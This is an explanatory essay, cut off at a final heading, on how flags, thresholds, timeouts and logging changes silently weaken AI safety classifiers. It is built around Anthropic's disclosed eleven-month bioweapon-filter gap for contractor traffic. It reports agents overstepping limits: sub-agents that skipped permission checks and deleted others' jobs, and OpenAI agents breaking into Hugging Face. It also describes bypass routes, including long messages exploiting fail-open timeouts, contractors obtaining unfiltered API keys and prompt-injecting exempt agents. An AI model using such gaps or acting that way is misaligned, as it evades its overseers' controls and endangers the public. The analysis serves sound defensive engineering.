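# How Settings Changed for Other Reasons Weaken the Safety of Deployed AI Systems

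## Which settings decide how safely an AI system behaves?

When someone types a question into an AI assistant, a language model writes the answer. Other software chooses which model will answer, puts instructions before the user's message, screens the message and the answer for harmful content, and keeps a record. All of this depends on the system's configuration, which is made up of settings. These are numbers, switches and passages of text that control the running system and that staff can change without retraining the model, often without writing new code. Teams often change them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as faster answers, smaller computing bills or fewer complaints.

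Safety controls are the parts of the system meant to prevent or detect harm. They include the model's training to refuse certain requests, any safety rules in its instructions, filters that block dangerous text, and the logs and human reviewers that catch some of what gets through. A safety regression is a change that makes a safety control work less well, whether or not anyone intended it. A team can cause one without touching anything it thinks of as a safety feature, because the settings it adjusts for speed or cost also affect how the system handles every request.

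### One request, from lookup to log

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The question is innocent, but it looks a little like a harmful one.

The system first looks up which feature flags and A/B tests apply to the user. A feature flag is a named switch that changes a running system's behaviour for some or all requests without a new release. Product engineers use flags to try a feature on a few users first, give staff early access, or turn off something broken. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions and compares measured outcomes. Growth and design teams use these tests to find out which version people prefer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* refers to age-appropriate safety boundaries for users under 18, so an age field in an account record can also affect the answer.

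The next setting is the choice of model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and difficulty. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions handle the remaining queries, so the question about cleaners may go to one model in the morning and another in the evening. Infrastructure and product teams usually own such rules and adjust them for speed, cost and user satisfaction. OpenAI trained its router partly on how often users switched models and which responses they preferred. It rolled the router back about four months after launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which linked the rollback to users' preference for speed over smarter answers.

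The system then adds the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that its prompt supplies the current date and encourages habits such as a standard format for code, and that it updates the text periodically. Those updates do not apply to developers who use the same models through the API, the interface by which other software sends requests directly. Product teams edit system prompts for tone, format and length. Any safety rules are in the same text, so someone who shortens the prompt to save money may also alter a safety rule.

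A classifier, usually a smaller model, scores the user's question for harmfulness. The threshold is the score at which the system acts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter called Jev in two arrangements. In the simple one, Jev blocks every question that scores 0.50 or more. In the tiered one, Jev blocks questions that score 0.90 or more and passes the rest to the model. It then checks the model's answer only if the question scored 0.30 or more.

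Safety staff usually choose these numbers, but much of the pressure to change them comes from users whose harmless questions the filter has blocked, an error called a false positive. Customers sometimes hold the controls themselves. Slack, the workplace messaging service, lets workspace administrators set its content safety filters to Maximum, Default or None, partly so that the filters do not block legitimate work such as searching for security information. Developers also respond to these complaints. Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This was a deliberate safety decision, and the company describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* how it retrained the classifier and verified that it still generally triggered on harmful content.

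The model writes its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding parameters determine how the system picks one. At a low temperature, the system picks the most likely token almost every time, and at a high temperature, unlikely tokens get more of a chance. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Developers tune both settings for variety or consistency, and they cap the length of answers to save money.

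Sometimes nobody on the team has chosen a setting's value. The experiments in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used a temperature of 0.2 and a maximum of 768 tokens but left top-p and several other parameters at the provider's defaults. The researchers did not record the exact model revision that the provider served. The software that sent their requests also added a directive to one model's system prompt, so that prompt was not empty even in the "no safety prompt" condition. A product team in a hurry may well know less about what it is running than these researchers, who documented their set-up with some care.

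Whether a classifier checks an answer before the user sees it can depend on the input filter's threshold. In the Jev study, the target model answered 774 of 970 prompts. Under the tiered thresholds, the input filter would block 481 of those 774 before the model answered, 214 would receive an answer that no filter checks, and only 79 would reach the output check. In that check, Jev received the answer without the question. Engineers responsible for response times often decide how long the system waits for a classifier and whether, if no verdict arrives, it fails open and lets the request through or fails closed and stops it.

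Engineers call such a filter a guardrail, meaning a check on a model's input or output that can block, alter or report it. Slack also uses the word for the safety instructions in its prompts. In A/B testing, a "guardrail metric" is instead a measure that the change under test must not worsen, such as crash rate or page-loading time. An experiment can pass all its guardrail metrics without measuring whether the AI system's guardrails still work.

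Last, the system writes a log for slower checks later. Anthropic, for example, strengthened Claude Opus 4's protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by using real-time classifiers on inputs and outputs, along with offline classification, in addition to the refusals it trains into its models. Data engineers and privacy lawyers tend to decide what share of traffic to log, which fields to keep and when to delete them, with storage costs and privacy law in mind, and those decisions limit what reviewers can find.

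*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the middle of this path as r = f(s, u), where u is the user's message, s is the system prompt, f is the model and r is its answer. A filter scores the pair (u, r) and replaces r with a refusal if the score exceeds a threshold. The model stays frozen, while the system prompt and the filtering policy vary. Practitioners in many organisations tune these two settings by hand. Each combination has its own results on four measures: how often malware requests succeed, how often jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat refusals) succeed, how much harm appears on benign prompts, and how long the user waits.

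### How a change made for one purpose reaches a safety control

There are at least four routes. The examples are invented.

- The setting is shared, so that one value governs both the thing the team wants to change and a safety control. A travel site shortens the time limit for all its background services so that pages load faster. The same limit applies to the harm classifier, which now often runs out of time, and the system fails open.
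- The control depends on something that the setting alters. A bank switches its assistant's replies from full sentences to terse bullet points because customers read them on phones. The output classifier learned from full sentences, and it gives harmful bullet points lower scores.
- The setting reaches people or traffic it was not meant for. A maker of school software gives its own testers a flag that turns the filters off, so that they can study raw replies. A tidy-up of the account lists then moves several thousand pupils into the testers' group.
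- The change alters the measurement that would reveal a loss. To save storage, a team starts to log one conversation in a hundred instead of all of them. The weekly count of harmful replies collapses, and the team takes the drop for an improvement.

A change to measurement may not hurt anyone by itself, but it hides damage from other changes. A single switch can also both cause damage and hide it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of its bioweapon filters on contractor traffic.

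### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers knew about this kind of hidden connection before chatbots existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on work at Google to explain why machine learning systems are cheap to launch and expensive to maintain. Technical debt is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the long-term cost of moving quickly in software. The paper calls one form of it entanglement. If the distribution of values in one of a model's inputs changes, the weight the model gives to each of the other inputs may change too, so nobody can improve one input in isolation. The paper names this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extends it to sampling methods, learning settings, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak".

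The principle applies only partly to a chat assistant. Sculley and colleagues had in mind systems that keep learning from new data, whereas a deployed language model usually has frozen weights, and editing its system prompt does not retrain it. But the model's answer still depends on the whole input at once, so an instruction has no fixed effect of its own. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports an example from a security benchmark. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a permission in the prompt as a narrow exception, while Claude Haiku and Mistral treated it as a mandate. Qwen 3 already behaved as the researchers wanted, and additional instructions made its behavior worse. These groupings come from a single benchmark and may not hold for other tasks or later versions. Still, a team that swaps the model and keeps the prompt cannot assume that the prompt will have the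 same effect.

Many changes to settings presumably have little effect on safety, so the slogan is too strong if taken literally. It is more useful as a warning that nobody can tell which changes those are just by reading them.

Thresholds are a clear example of the problem. Engineers often set them by hand, and Sculley and colleagues note that an old threshold may no longer be valid after the model behind it is updated. A filter can therefore get weaker even though its threshold stays at 0.50 and no one edits a safety setting. They also object to storing such values as bare numbers, without recording whether they are decision thresholds or which model's predictions they apply to.

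Sculley and colleagues use the term "configuration debt" for problems that build up in a system's settings. In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, yet engineers may treat configuration as an afterthought and see no need to test it. Code from old experiments also stays behind as dormant branches. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Sculley and colleagues wanted configurations to go through full code review and to be designed so that manual errors are hard to make and differences are easy to see.

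All this evidence is testimony from one company's engineers rather than measurement. Later reviews suggest that the problem is common and persistent. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021) found configuration debt in 8 of 21 studies, often as files that nobody had documented, versioned or tested. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists entanglement. But such reviews count how often researchers mention a problem, which is weak evidence of how often it hurts anyone.

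### What the approval of a model covers

Before a release, a company tests the model and someone approves it. The tests always run in a particular configuration, and the results apply only to that configuration. *RADE* (2026) argues more generally that assessments should cover the whole system that turns a request and its context into a sequence of actions, because the same model can be a sensible choice in one setting and a poor one in another.

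Safeguards can substantially change how well a model resists attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a table, reproduced by the developer Simon Willison, on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page). With safeguards, Opus 4 prevented 89% of attacks and the older Sonnet 3.7 prevented 88%. Without them, Sonnet 3.7 did better, preventing 74% to Opus 4's 71%.

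A system prompt alone can have the same effect. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports how often its models acknowledge other points of view, a measure of even-handedness rather than harm. Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4% versus 45.7%), but more often on claude.ai (60.2% versus 52.9%), where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed. On this measure, the new model was at least as good as the old one in only one of the two configurations.

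Testers sometimes deliberately evaluate a model without its live configuration. *Protecting well-being of users* explains that Anthropic runs its evaluations on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. That aim is reasonable, but the results don't show how the product behaves with the prompt in place. Companies also ship one model in several configurations. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model. Fable has additional safety measures and is generally available, while Mythos lacks those measures and is available only to approved organisations. Approving Mythos for those organisations would not justify giving it to everyone.

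In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI is judging its own safeguards, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is right, the configuration determined whether the attack happened.

Nobody can test every configuration, since just twenty independent on/off flags allow 1,048,576 combinations. In practice, approval rests on testing some configurations and judging that the rest do not differ in ways that matter. OpenAI made that judgement explicitly for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with a parallel computing setting. According to 4o4-ai's blog commentary *GPT-5.5 system card*, OpenAI evaluated the Pro version separately only where the setting "could materially impact" the risks or the safeguards. Somebody at OpenAI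 therefore had to consider whether a computing setting could affect safety, which a team changing a flag to make pages load faster has no particular reason to do.

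## How can a feature flag switch off a safeguard nobody meant to touch?

The clearest published case is in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, released on 14 August 2026. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For about eleven months, those classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers, because the contractors' traffic carried a feature flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use.

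### The gap in the biological filters

The classifiers arrived with the models that Anthropic deployed in May 2025. Getting past an earlier version took a lot of work, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people beat the classifiers on the first question. Only four got answers to all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic acknowledged that the production classifiers were smaller and might be less robust. Still, a contractor on the human-feedback platforms had no such classifier to beat at all. (Claude's training to refuse is a separate control, and the accounts of the case concern only the classifiers.)

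The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had this access between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the same document, gives the same totals. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic writes that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the weaker class of attacker it worries about. It adds that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. A job in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, would have been enough. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

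The flag turned off the logging as well as the blocking, so traffic that the classifiers would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". It is less clear whether the classifiers still ran. The Next Web reports that they did not run on this traffic, but rud.is reports that the traffic ran without "blocking" classifiers, which could also mean that Anthropic's system ran them and discarded the results.

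In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the contractors' traffic carried an "internal use" flag. None of these writers explains who set the flag or whether it was older than the classifiers. Anthropic's own teams worked on the same infrastructure, so one guess is that the flag was once accurate for most of the traffic and that nobody reviewed it when the contractors came.

It is also unclear how Anthropic found the gap. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) places the discovery after the company's previous risk report, in February 2026, but doesn't explain what led to it. An outside tip alerted Anthropic to a different problem on the same platforms in April 2026, and the filter gap ended that same month. Investigating one problem may have revealed the other, but none of the accounts makes that link.

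The classifiers had never worked on this traffic, because the gap had existed since they first went live. Strictly speaking, this was a gap in coverage and not a safety regression, since nothing became worse. A test comparing today's behaviour with last month's would therefore have passed every time, because these platforms were just as unprotected last month. None of the accounts describes an experiment on the contractors.

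### What a review could still find

With no record of flagged traffic, Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every human turn from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

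They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find what Anthropic calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, whose content could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That argument depends on how the company expects an attacker to use a model. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, but it acknowledged some uncertainty about whether a shorter exchange could be enough. thezvi argues that an attacker might be stuck on one or two problems that a single conversation could solve. Short conversations also don't show that a contractor's access was brief. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over the eleven months, though most of that was presumably ordinary paid work.

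A larger weakness is that staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. According to Anthropic's footnote, red-teaming is the sort of job that would have let an attacker in. An attacker's harmful question would have looked like part of that job and ended up among those transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been worrying, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The first pass could also have missed harmful exchanges, because Sonnet 5 looked at what people typed, and a harmless-looking question can get a harmful answer.

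Anthropic's conclusion is still probably right, though it is a judgement about likelihood. Very few people want to build these weapons, as thezvi observes, and the review covered the whole period.

Anthropic's February report rated the risk as "very low" while the gap was still open, and it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Because of the discovery, the company now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low". According to rud.is, this correction applies to existing chemical and biological weapons, not novel ones. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts in harmful ways, from very low to low, but that was because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations unrelated to the flag.

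Anthropic also writes that there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same document already contains some support for this. thezvi quotes a passage from it about filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of Claude's training data. Someone had misconfigured the filters, and for several model generations nobody noticed that they were failing to remove the transcripts. Those filters work on training data and not on live conversations, but the failure is much the same, because people relied on a filter that was doing nothing.

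This doesn't show how common such gaps are across the industry. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. Until those developers report what they find, the lack of published failures is only weak evidence for or against their having the same gaps.

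### Four kinds of flag

The software consultant Pete Hodgson popularised a division of feature flags into four kinds by purpose. The last column applies this division to safety controls.

| Kind | What it is for | Usual life | How it can weaken a safety control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Shipping new code switched off, then turning it on gradually | Days or weeks | Someone deletes the flag, and the program falls back on an old default |
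| Experiment | Splitting users at random to compare two versions | Until the result is clear | One group has a weaker control during the test, and everyone has it if that version wins |
| Operational | Letting staff reduce load or shut off a failing part quickly | Short, or years for an emergency switch | Someone turns off a slow filter in an emergency and forgets to restore it |
| Permission | Giving some people features or freedoms that others lack | Often years | The group changes while its exemption stays the same |

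Anthropic's flag behaved like a permission flag, which seems to be the most dangerous kind to have near a safety control. Permission flags last a long time, and they work as intended for the users their authors had in mind, so the engineer who wrote the rule and tests it from a staff account will see it work perfectly.

Operational flags come next. They let one person act at three in the morning without waiting for a review, which is sensible when a recommendation panel breaks but much less so when the harm classifier does. Experiment flags at least have a planned end and someone monitoring the metrics, although those metrics may not include safety. Release flags should be the least worrying because they are meant to be removed within weeks, but in practice teams leave them in place, and they become the dormant branches that Sculley and colleagues warned about.

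A flag can also change from one kind to another. For example, a team might create a release flag so that staff can try a model before its filters are ready. If the staff keep using the flag after the filters are ready because working without them is convenient, the temporary flag becomes a permanent exemption that nobody approved.

### How an exemption reaches new people

Some exemptions are necessary. A company can't test whether a model knows dangerous biology if a filter blocks every question, and a legitimate vaccine laboratory may need answers that the public shouldn't get. In October 2024, when it was planning these safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it would grant such access based on how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its work was. Anthropic (2026) still includes the plan on its policy page and describes the vetting as a "compensating control", meaning a protection the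 company adds to replace one it relaxes. The safeguards report of May 2025 describes the same arrangement, with a manual review of each user's organisation, policy compliance and information security.

A flag can exempt requests from a safeguard without the check that justified the exemption. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that requests marked "internal" skip the filter. At the time, only employees can send such requests, and the company has vetted its employees. The mark records only where a request came from, but the engineer is using it as proof that the sender has been vetted. Later, another team builds a platform for contractors and reuses the internal connection because it already works and has generous usage limits. The contractors' requests now carry the mark and skip the filter, even though nobody has vetted the contractors. Nobody has edited the rule either, so safety reviewers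 have no change to the filter to review.

Anthropic's 2025 report lists exploiting exemptions for trusted users as one way an attacker might get sustained help, but calls it unlikely given the company's safeguards. Anthropic was then thinking about organisations it had vetted. It was paying outside firms to watch for access keys leaked from exempt customers, while a far larger exempt group was growing on its own platforms.

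The exemption could then spread further. The April 2026 tip concerned a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks. It too was running without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Vetting at the hiring stage would not have covered this, because an exemption attached to a key applies to anyone who holds it.

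Software can inherit an exemption as well. rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was outside both the logs and the automated monitoring. The employee gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools) an open-ended job on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents that were also outside the monitoring and skipped the usual permission checks because of old instructions. People found out when one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

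Anthropic also considers a scenario in which an outsider uses the exemption by hijacking an exempt agent. The agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts to work on a weapon for whoever wrote them. Anthropic rates meaningful help by this route as extremely unlikely. Its most interesting argument, according to rud.is, is economic. Anyone who could reliably hijack exempt agents could already use them for free computing on ordinary tasks, which is an easier and more profitable crime, and no one is known to have built a significant operation of that kind. The argument is reasonable for outsiders, but it doesn't apply to the contractors, who already had the exemption and didn't need to hijack anything.

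Thezvi concludes that when someone claims to have beaten a model's classifiers, there is a good chance that they found traffic the classifiers did not cover and didn't need a clever prompt.

### One flag, two effects

An engineer might want one switch for blocking and logging because people who test filters type harmful questions all day. If the classifiers log every question, the reviewers' queue fills with colleagues' tests, and real cases get harder to find. Anthropic's own teams produced 63% of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged.

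But the two functions protect against different failures. Blocking stops a harmful answer, while logging lets staff see that a harmful request arrived. Logging is more useful when someone has turned off blocking by mistake. With blocking off and logging on, the contractors' red-teaming would have produced regular warnings from a platform supposedly used only by employees. A reviewer might have dismissed the first few, then noticed that none of the users were in the staff directory. With both off, there were no warnings, just as there would be if nobody had sent a harmful request. Staff could tell these situations apart only by counting all the requests a classifier had scored, harmful or not.

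The better design has two flags, or one flag that labels internal traffic instead of leaving it unrecorded. Internal traffic would still go through the classifier, the system would store each verdict with the label "internal", and reviewers could hide those entries. This takes some computing and storage, but it lets people correct a mistaken label, because anyone who later doubts it can look up everything it covered.

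Anthropic was fortunate to have the transcripts, because without them it could have reported that 50,000 people had used unfiltered models but not what they had done. The company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to rud.is, and until now it has agreed to keep no data for some customers. If traffic is kept for only 30 days, a review of an eleven-month gap would cover just the final month.

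### When the flag has no value

A program looks up a feature flag's value as it runs instead of storing it in the code. When a request arrives, the program sends the flag's name to a flag service, along with some facts about the user, such as account type and country. The service applies its rules and returns a value. The programmer also writes a default into the code, which the program uses if the service does not respond, the flag no longer exists, or the returned value is invalid.

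"Off" is the natural default for an ordinary feature. If the program can't find out whether a customer should see the new shopping basket, it shows the old one. Teams get used to this default and apply it everywhere, including to flags that control safety filters. If the program can't read one of those flags, it runs without the filter.

The effect of a flag service failure depends largely on how the flag is named. Either `filter_on` or `skip_filter` could control the same filter. If the default is false, a failure turns the filter off under the first name and leaves it on under the second. An engineer who follows a team's rule that every flag defaults to false can therefore get a safe or an unsafe result, and a reviewer reading the line of code may well not notice which.

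An outage of the flag service can turn off a safety filter on some servers but not others, which makes the fault hard to diagnose. Many flag systems store the last values they received, so servers that were already running keep using them. A server that starts during the outage has no stored values and uses the default, which may leave the filter off. Suppose a company with forty servers adds ten more during an outage. A fifth of its traffic may go unfiltered until the service recovers, and a user who reports an answer the filter should have blocked and then tries again will probably reach one of the original forty, where the filter still works.

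Deleting old flags can switch off a safeguard permanently. Suppose a team releases a filter behind a flag called `filter_on`, raises it from 1% of traffic to 100%, and leaves it there for six months. Somebody then cleans up the dashboard by deleting flags that have not changed in that time. This is normally good practice, but `filter_on` only looks unused because the filter has been working and nobody has needed to change it. The code still looks up `filter_on`, but the flag service no longer has it, so the program uses its default of false and the filter turns off.

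Missing user data can switch off a safeguard in a similar way. A rule may apply stricter filters to users under 18. If a new sign-up page does not ask for an age, the rule has no age to check and gives the user the default setting for everyone else. The flag service is working normally, so it records no error.

### When the classifier does not answer in time

A classifier that runs before the answer appears makes the user wait longer, so engineers set a timeout. If the classifier doesn't finish in time, the system either shows the answer without the check (fails open) or withholds it (fails closed).

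A change made for speed can turn this into a safety problem. A hypothetical service handles a million requests a day, gives its classifier 500 milliseconds to check each one, and fails open, so requests that take longer go through unchecked. At that limit, 0.1% take too long, which is 1,000 a day. An engineer trying to make the product feel faster cuts the limit to 250 milliseconds. Now 3% take too long, and 30,000 requests a day go unchecked. The classifier and its threshold haven't changed, and its accuracy on the requests it finishes may even look slightly better if the slow requests are the hard ones.

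The unchecked requests are probably more likely to be long or to arrive when the system is busy, because such requests generally take longer to score. A user who notices that very long messages get through can make every message very long, and so bypass the filter however well it detects harm.

A system that fails closed refuses any request the classifier hasn't checked. This avoids those problems, but the same change would then block 30,000 mostly harmless requests a day, and a classifier outage would take down the whole product. Customers complain about refusals, while almost nobody complains that a filter failed to check a harmless question, so a team that starts out failing closed will be under constant pressure to let unchecked requests through instead.

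The choice can differ by type of harm. Failing closed seems clearly right for biological weapons, where one successful misuse could be catastrophic and few legitimate users would notice a short interruption, but it would be excessive for mild profanity. Intermediate options include sending the request to a smaller, faster classifier or to a less capable model when the main classifier is late.

Whatever the choice, the record has to distinguish "checked and passed" from "not checked". A programmer may set a variable called `harmful` to false at the start and let the classifier change it to true. If the classifier crashes, the variable stays false. The log then records a pass for a check that never finished, and the program fails open even though nobody decided it should.

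### Checking text that the user has already read

Chat assistants usually stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. This conflicts with output filters, because a filter that checks the answer as a whole has to wait until it is complete, and the user sees nothing in the meantime.

Anthropic's plans of October 2024 include two ways around this. In the first, a classifier updates its score as each token appears, so the system can stop an answer partway through. In the second, asynchronous checking, the classifier runs separately from the conversation, so the user does not wait for it. Anthropic wanted this to allow more thorough analysis than a real-time check does. In one version, a small, cheap model would scan the content and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

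How much harmful text the user sees depends on how far the classifier lags behind the model. Suppose the model writes r tokens a second and the classifier checks the text in blocks of c tokens, taking d seconds per block. If the harmful passage starts at the beginning of a block, the user will have seen up to c + r × d tokens by the time the classifier flags it. With 60 tokens a second, blocks of 200 tokens and half a second per block, that makes 230 tokens, or around 170 words. That is only the opening of a long set of instructions, but it is enough to reveal a single dangerous detail, such as a temperature or the name of an ingredient.

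The interface can then delete the text from the screen, which helps if the user is a child who has not finished reading. Deleting it doesn't help if the text went to another company's software, which stored each word as it arrived. The delay matters even more with an agent, because the model's output may be a command, such as one to send an email, and the agent may have carried it out before the classifier flags it.

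Asynchronous checking is still clearly useful as an extra layer behind a filter that blocks answers. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they have more time and computing power. It becomes a problem when a team moves the blocking filter itself into the background to shorten the wait. The classifier still checks every answer and flags the same ones, so the chart of flagged answers looks the same as before, but those answers now reach users.

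## What happens when a filter's threshold is moved?

Raising a filter's threshold, the score at which it acts, can let more harm through even if the filter covers every user and always finishes in time. Some harmless questions score higher than some well-disguised harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and a lower one does the reverse.

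### The arithmetic of a looser threshold

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Users complain that the filter blocks harmless requests, so a product team raises the threshold.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 85 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 10,000 (1%) | about 3,000 (0.3%) |
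| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Share of all requests handled correctly | 99.0% | 99.7% |

About 7,000 fewer people a day are wrongly blocked, and complaints fall. Misses have tripled, but nobody sees them, because a person who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to report it. Overall accuracy goes up, and ten more misses per million requests are far too few for an ordinary A/B test to detect.

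The team has let through one more harmful request for every 700 harmless ones it has unblocked. That is worthwhile if the harm is a mild insult, but not if it is a recipe for nerve gas, because ten more a day is 3,650 a year. When someone loosens a threshold just to reduce complaints, probably nobody calculates this ratio.

False positives are also much easier to measure than misses. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a rule for how many harmless examples a team needs, n ≈ 4 / (r²p), where p is the false-positive rate and r is the relative error the team will accept. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless requests, which the imaginary service receives in about an hour and a half. Measuring a 5% miss rate equally precisely takes 1,280 harmful requests, which the service receives in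 nearly two weeks. The team would also have to find all of them, including the ones the filter missed, which would require a more accurate way to detect harmful requests than the filter itself.

### Other people use the same flags

A filter's score often triggers more than blocks. Berlin describes a single score that triggers a block at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an alert at 1% and an escalation at 10%. A simpler system uses one threshold for all three actions, and the staff who work with the flags may not hear that it has moved.

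Suppose the imaginary service has enough reviewers to read 500 flagged requests a day, chosen at random. At the old threshold they find about five harmful ones. At the new threshold they find about 14, because the queue contains fewer harmless requests. This benefits the reviewers, but the filter now catches ten fewer harmful requests a day. Those ten never reach the queue, so a manager who sees confirmed cases nearly triple may well think the filter has improved.

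Moving the threshold also changes which accounts are suspended. Suppose the service suspends an account after three flags, and the filter's errors are independent. Someone who sends three harmful requests has an 86% chance of suspension at the old threshold and 61% at the new one. The chance of wrongly suspending someone who sends 100 harmless requests also falls, from about 8% to below 0.4%.

A looser threshold does not have to weaken enforcement if the enforcement team knows about the change, because the team could then suspend accounts after two flags instead. It would suspend 94% of the people who send three harmful requests and about 4% of honest customers, both better than under the original arrangement. The real gain would be smaller, since a disguise that gets past the filter once will often get past it again.

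Flags also affect later versions of the system. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that when detection processes flag a problem, staff may update the reward models that score answers during training, or adjust the system prompt of a deployed model. A looser threshold removes the best-disguised requests from the material staff use for these changes. The effect is worse if a team builds its test set from past flags, because the filter has already caught every request in that set and will catch nearly all of them again.

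### Two filters in a row

Running an accurate classifier on every request takes a lot of compute, so some companies first screen all traffic with a classifier that uses less. It passes anything suspicious to the accurate one, which makes the decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a case to a manager. The first classifier can have many false positives because the requests it flags get a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

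The two catch rates multiply. If the lightweight classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and the accurate one catches 90% of those it receives, the pair catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If an engineer then relaxes the lightweight classifier's threshold to save computation and its catch rate falls to 80%, the pair catches 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. It now misses 28 of every 100 harmful requests, up from 14.5. The accurate classifier, which most people on the team would think of as "the filter", still catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and passes all its own tests.

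The 72% figure depends on the accurate classifier catching the same share of the requests that remain. The relaxed classifier misses another 15 of every 100 harmful requests. If those 15 include all the requests that the accurate classifier would have missed anyway, the pair still catches 80%. If the accurate classifier would have caught all 15, the pair catches only 70.5%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One part of the system, a probe, takes little compute because it applies a simple formula to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. In tests on jailbreak attempts, a probe and an ordinary classifier agreed less than two ordinary classifiers did about which attempts looked worst. This helps when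 the system averages their scores, as this one does. The lower agreement also suggests that the more accurate classifier would have caught a fair number of the requests that a relaxed probe no longer flags.

The same system shows why someone might want to relax the probe. Anthropic ran the system for a month in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would not have been refused. In a cascade like this, nearly all the cost comes from the classifier that examines escalated exchanges. To someone trying to cut costs, that classifier looks like an expensive check that almost never finds anything. Halving the escalations would roughly halve the cost without users noticing.

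In an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the cheap classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks, and set the accurate classifier's threshold according to how many ordinary conversations it flagged. An engineer who later adjusts the cheap classifier's threshold based only on cost ignores the detection rate it was chosen to achieve.

### The same number can come to mean something else

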